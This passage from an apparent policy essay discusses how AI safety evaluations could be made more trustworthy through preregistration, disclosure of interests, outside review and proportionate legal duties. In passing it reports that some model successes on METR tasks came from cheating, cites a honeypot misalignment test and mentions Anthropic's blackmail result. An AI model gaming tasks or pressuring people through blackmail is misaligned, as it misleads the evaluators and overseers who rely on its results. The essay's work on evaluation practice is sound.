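| Legislators and regulators | Legal duties and fines | Whatever the law leaves out, which may include small developers, evaluators and campaign groups |

Conferences have the clearest rules. NeurIPS has a funding disclosure and a checklist. In 2025, authors had to state on the checklist whether they had described their experimental settings, reported uncertainty and released data and code, but they could answer "no" and explain why. The checklist had no question about preregistration. Vaccaro, whose template for registered plans appeared at ICML, wants venues at least to have authors state whether they preregistered a study and, if they didn't, justify that choice. She also wants reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tested. These changes would take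 little effort, and if authors said they hadn't preregistered, readers would know to treat the results as exploratory.

Vaccaro also proposes that funders consider making preregistration a condition of grants for experiments with AI agents. A few large donors could reach many of the AI safety groups outside the companies this way, but they would need good records. *Challenges for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* (Knowles, Ha and colleagues, 2020) describes how Britain's Medical Research Council combined grant applications, monitoring systems and a public registry to identify the trials it had funded. A donor can avoid much of that work by asking for a link to the plan before paying the second instalment and a link to the data before paying the last.

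### The guidance of 2026

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that standards require each outside evaluator's report to explain what claim the test supports, what the tasks involve, which system the evaluator tested, how much computing power and how many attempts the model got, how the evaluator drew out its abilities, and what might have distorted the score. These disclosures would be subject to security and confidentiality limits.

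The recommendations address real problems. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes achieved by cheating. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit.

OpenAI's recommendations do not cover funding, interests or preregistration, where a developer's influence would show. They also ask evaluators who test the abilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's own coding tool. This is reasonable for measuring what an OpenAI model can do. OpenAI also suggests using the open-source version of Codex to rank models from several companies, which is less reasonable because its own models may be better suited to the tool than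 their rivals are. The recommendations are not binding on anyone, including OpenAI.

Governments issued their own guidance in July through the AAIMES Network (the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), which brings together public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its first guidance document, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises outside evaluators to keep full logs, check AI graders against human graders, and record which settings they tried and discarded. It also advises them to divide a test's questions into a few for early experiments, 70–80% for refining the method and 20–30% for the final score.

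The network calls preregistration best practice only in the glossary, which describes it as evaluators documenting, reviewing and approving their experiments and draft reports before they start work with the model. The definition does not mention a public registry or a time stamp, so an evaluator could satisfy it with an unpublished internal memo. The guidance has no rule on disclosing interests. It is voluntary, although a government could make following it a condition of a contract.

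Neither document would have helped much with the GPT-6 Astra honeypot result. OpenAI leaves misalignment tests for later work, and the network excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These tests therefore have the least official guidance, even though their findings depend most on a convenient choice of scenario.

Evaluators have started to write their own standards. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the San Diego launch of a network of independent evaluators, the organisers planned to release a new standard for independent evaluations at the event. The speakers included staff from METR, RAND and SecureBio. Such a standard could help evaluators negotiate with developers, who would find it harder to get better terms from another evaluator. It only works if members turn down work that doesn't meet the standard, which is hard for a small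 group that needs access from developers to stay relevant.

### What the law requires

Of the measures in the table, only legislation can compel a developer to publish something on its own website. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, the state's law on safety documents, but that is a small penalty for a company that plans to invest $1 billion in outside evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer's evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

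OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both sets of requirements, which shows that legislation can get a developer to put its practices in writing. However, neither SB 53 nor the Code appears to require a public test plan or the release of transcripts. A regulator that wants to check a developer's claims also needs people who can interpret the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues discuss one possible answer, in which governments designate and oversee independent verification organisations, and whoever pays for an evaluation is kept separate from whoever carries it out.

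### What the practices cost

Developers release models so often that any delay matters to them. Writing a plan adds little delay, because a team can write most of it before the model exists and reuse it for the next one. Outside review is slower. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic came out 12 weeks after its access began, longer than the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside evaluator who starts when the model is finished will often be too late, so a developer that wants such a check has to give access during training.

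Small groups bear a heavier burden, and the gap between large and small trial sponsors suggests that they would break the rules more often, even with good intentions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lacked shared standards, tools and protections, and that the work was concentrated in well-resourced places. Computing is another expense. If good practice meant running every test at 100 million tokens, a small group might have to ask the developer for free credits. The group would then depend more on the developer because of a rule meant to make its findings more credible. The AAIMES Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

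Following the network's advice to reserve questions for the final score can make a small test less precise. If an evaluator has 100 questions and reserves 30, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 10 if all 100 are used. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb, and a team with few questions may do better to settle its method on a different test and then use every question once.

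The other risk is that a badge replaces scrutiny. Vaccaro mentions journals that award badges for open practices as a model for AI venues. A badge for preregistration would show that a plan exists, but the discrepancies Talebi and colleagues reported and the changes to *IatroBench* show that somebody has to read the plan. A venue that awards badges should therefore audit some of them. Suppose an organisation publishes 20 studies a year and, in five of them, departs from its plan without saying so. An auditor who picks two of the 20 at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one of the five. At the pace of Goldacre's team, the audit would take at most two working days.

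### Should duties grow with the stakes?

Medicine already has lighter requirements for some studies than for others. The US reporting law, for example, exempts the earliest drug trials. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light testing to see whether there is anything to pursue.

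It makes sense for AI safety to have different standards for different claims. A researcher who notices a model doing something alarming should be able to publish the transcript that afternoon. A developer who claims that a model is safe enough to release to millions of people should have to show much more. A single standard would either keep the researcher from publishing or be too weak for the developer.

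The main argument against sorting findings by importance is that nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Anthropic's blackmail result began as a brief passage in a long system card and became one of the best-known findings in the field. If developers do the sorting, they also have an obvious reason to call an awkward test minor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also wants the depth of outside assessments to match the risk, but it lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. If the British universities are any guide, organisations will ignore whatever falls just below the threshold.

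Proportionate rules are still better than uniform ones, as long as everyone meets a minimum and whoever relies on a finding decides when it needs more than that. A regulator who wants to base a rule on a small team's study can first ask for a preregistered replication. The team doesn't have to guess whether a regulator will be interested, and a developer can't lower the standard by relabelling its test.

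### Two minimum sets

| | A small team's study | A developer's decision to release a model |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | One paragraph on funders, amounts, access terms and each author's ties | The same, plus who made the decision and whether they own shares |
| Plan | One page on a public registry before the main runs, including what the team has already tried | Thresholds, minimum elicitation effort and the response to each result, registered or hashed before the final tests |
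| Results | Every planned outcome, and a list of changes to the plan | Every attempt, with safeguards on and off |
| Records | Prompts, code, item-level scores and transcripts, except for hazardous or private parts | The same, with the complete file open to an outside reader and kept for at least five years |
| Check | Someone outside the team compares the report with the plan | An outside evaluator, whose report the developer cannot veto, checks whether the evidence supports the decision |

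There are few good figures for how much work these practices take. The small team can register on the OSF for free, and the final comparison should take hours rather than days if a drug trial is a fair guide. Preparing the transcripts will take longest if they contain personal data. For the developer, a thorough outside assessment may take roughly 12 weeks, judging by METR's, and a draft review may add two or three more. That is too much work for every minor update. A developer could follow all the practices when a model's abilities jump and, for smaller releases, rerun the registered tests and report what changed.

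A small team that can't manage even the shorter list should start with the steps it can't do later. It can write a disclosure statement or tidy its code a month after publication, but it can't backdate a plan, and it may not be able to recreate unsaved transcripts once the developer has withdrawn the model.
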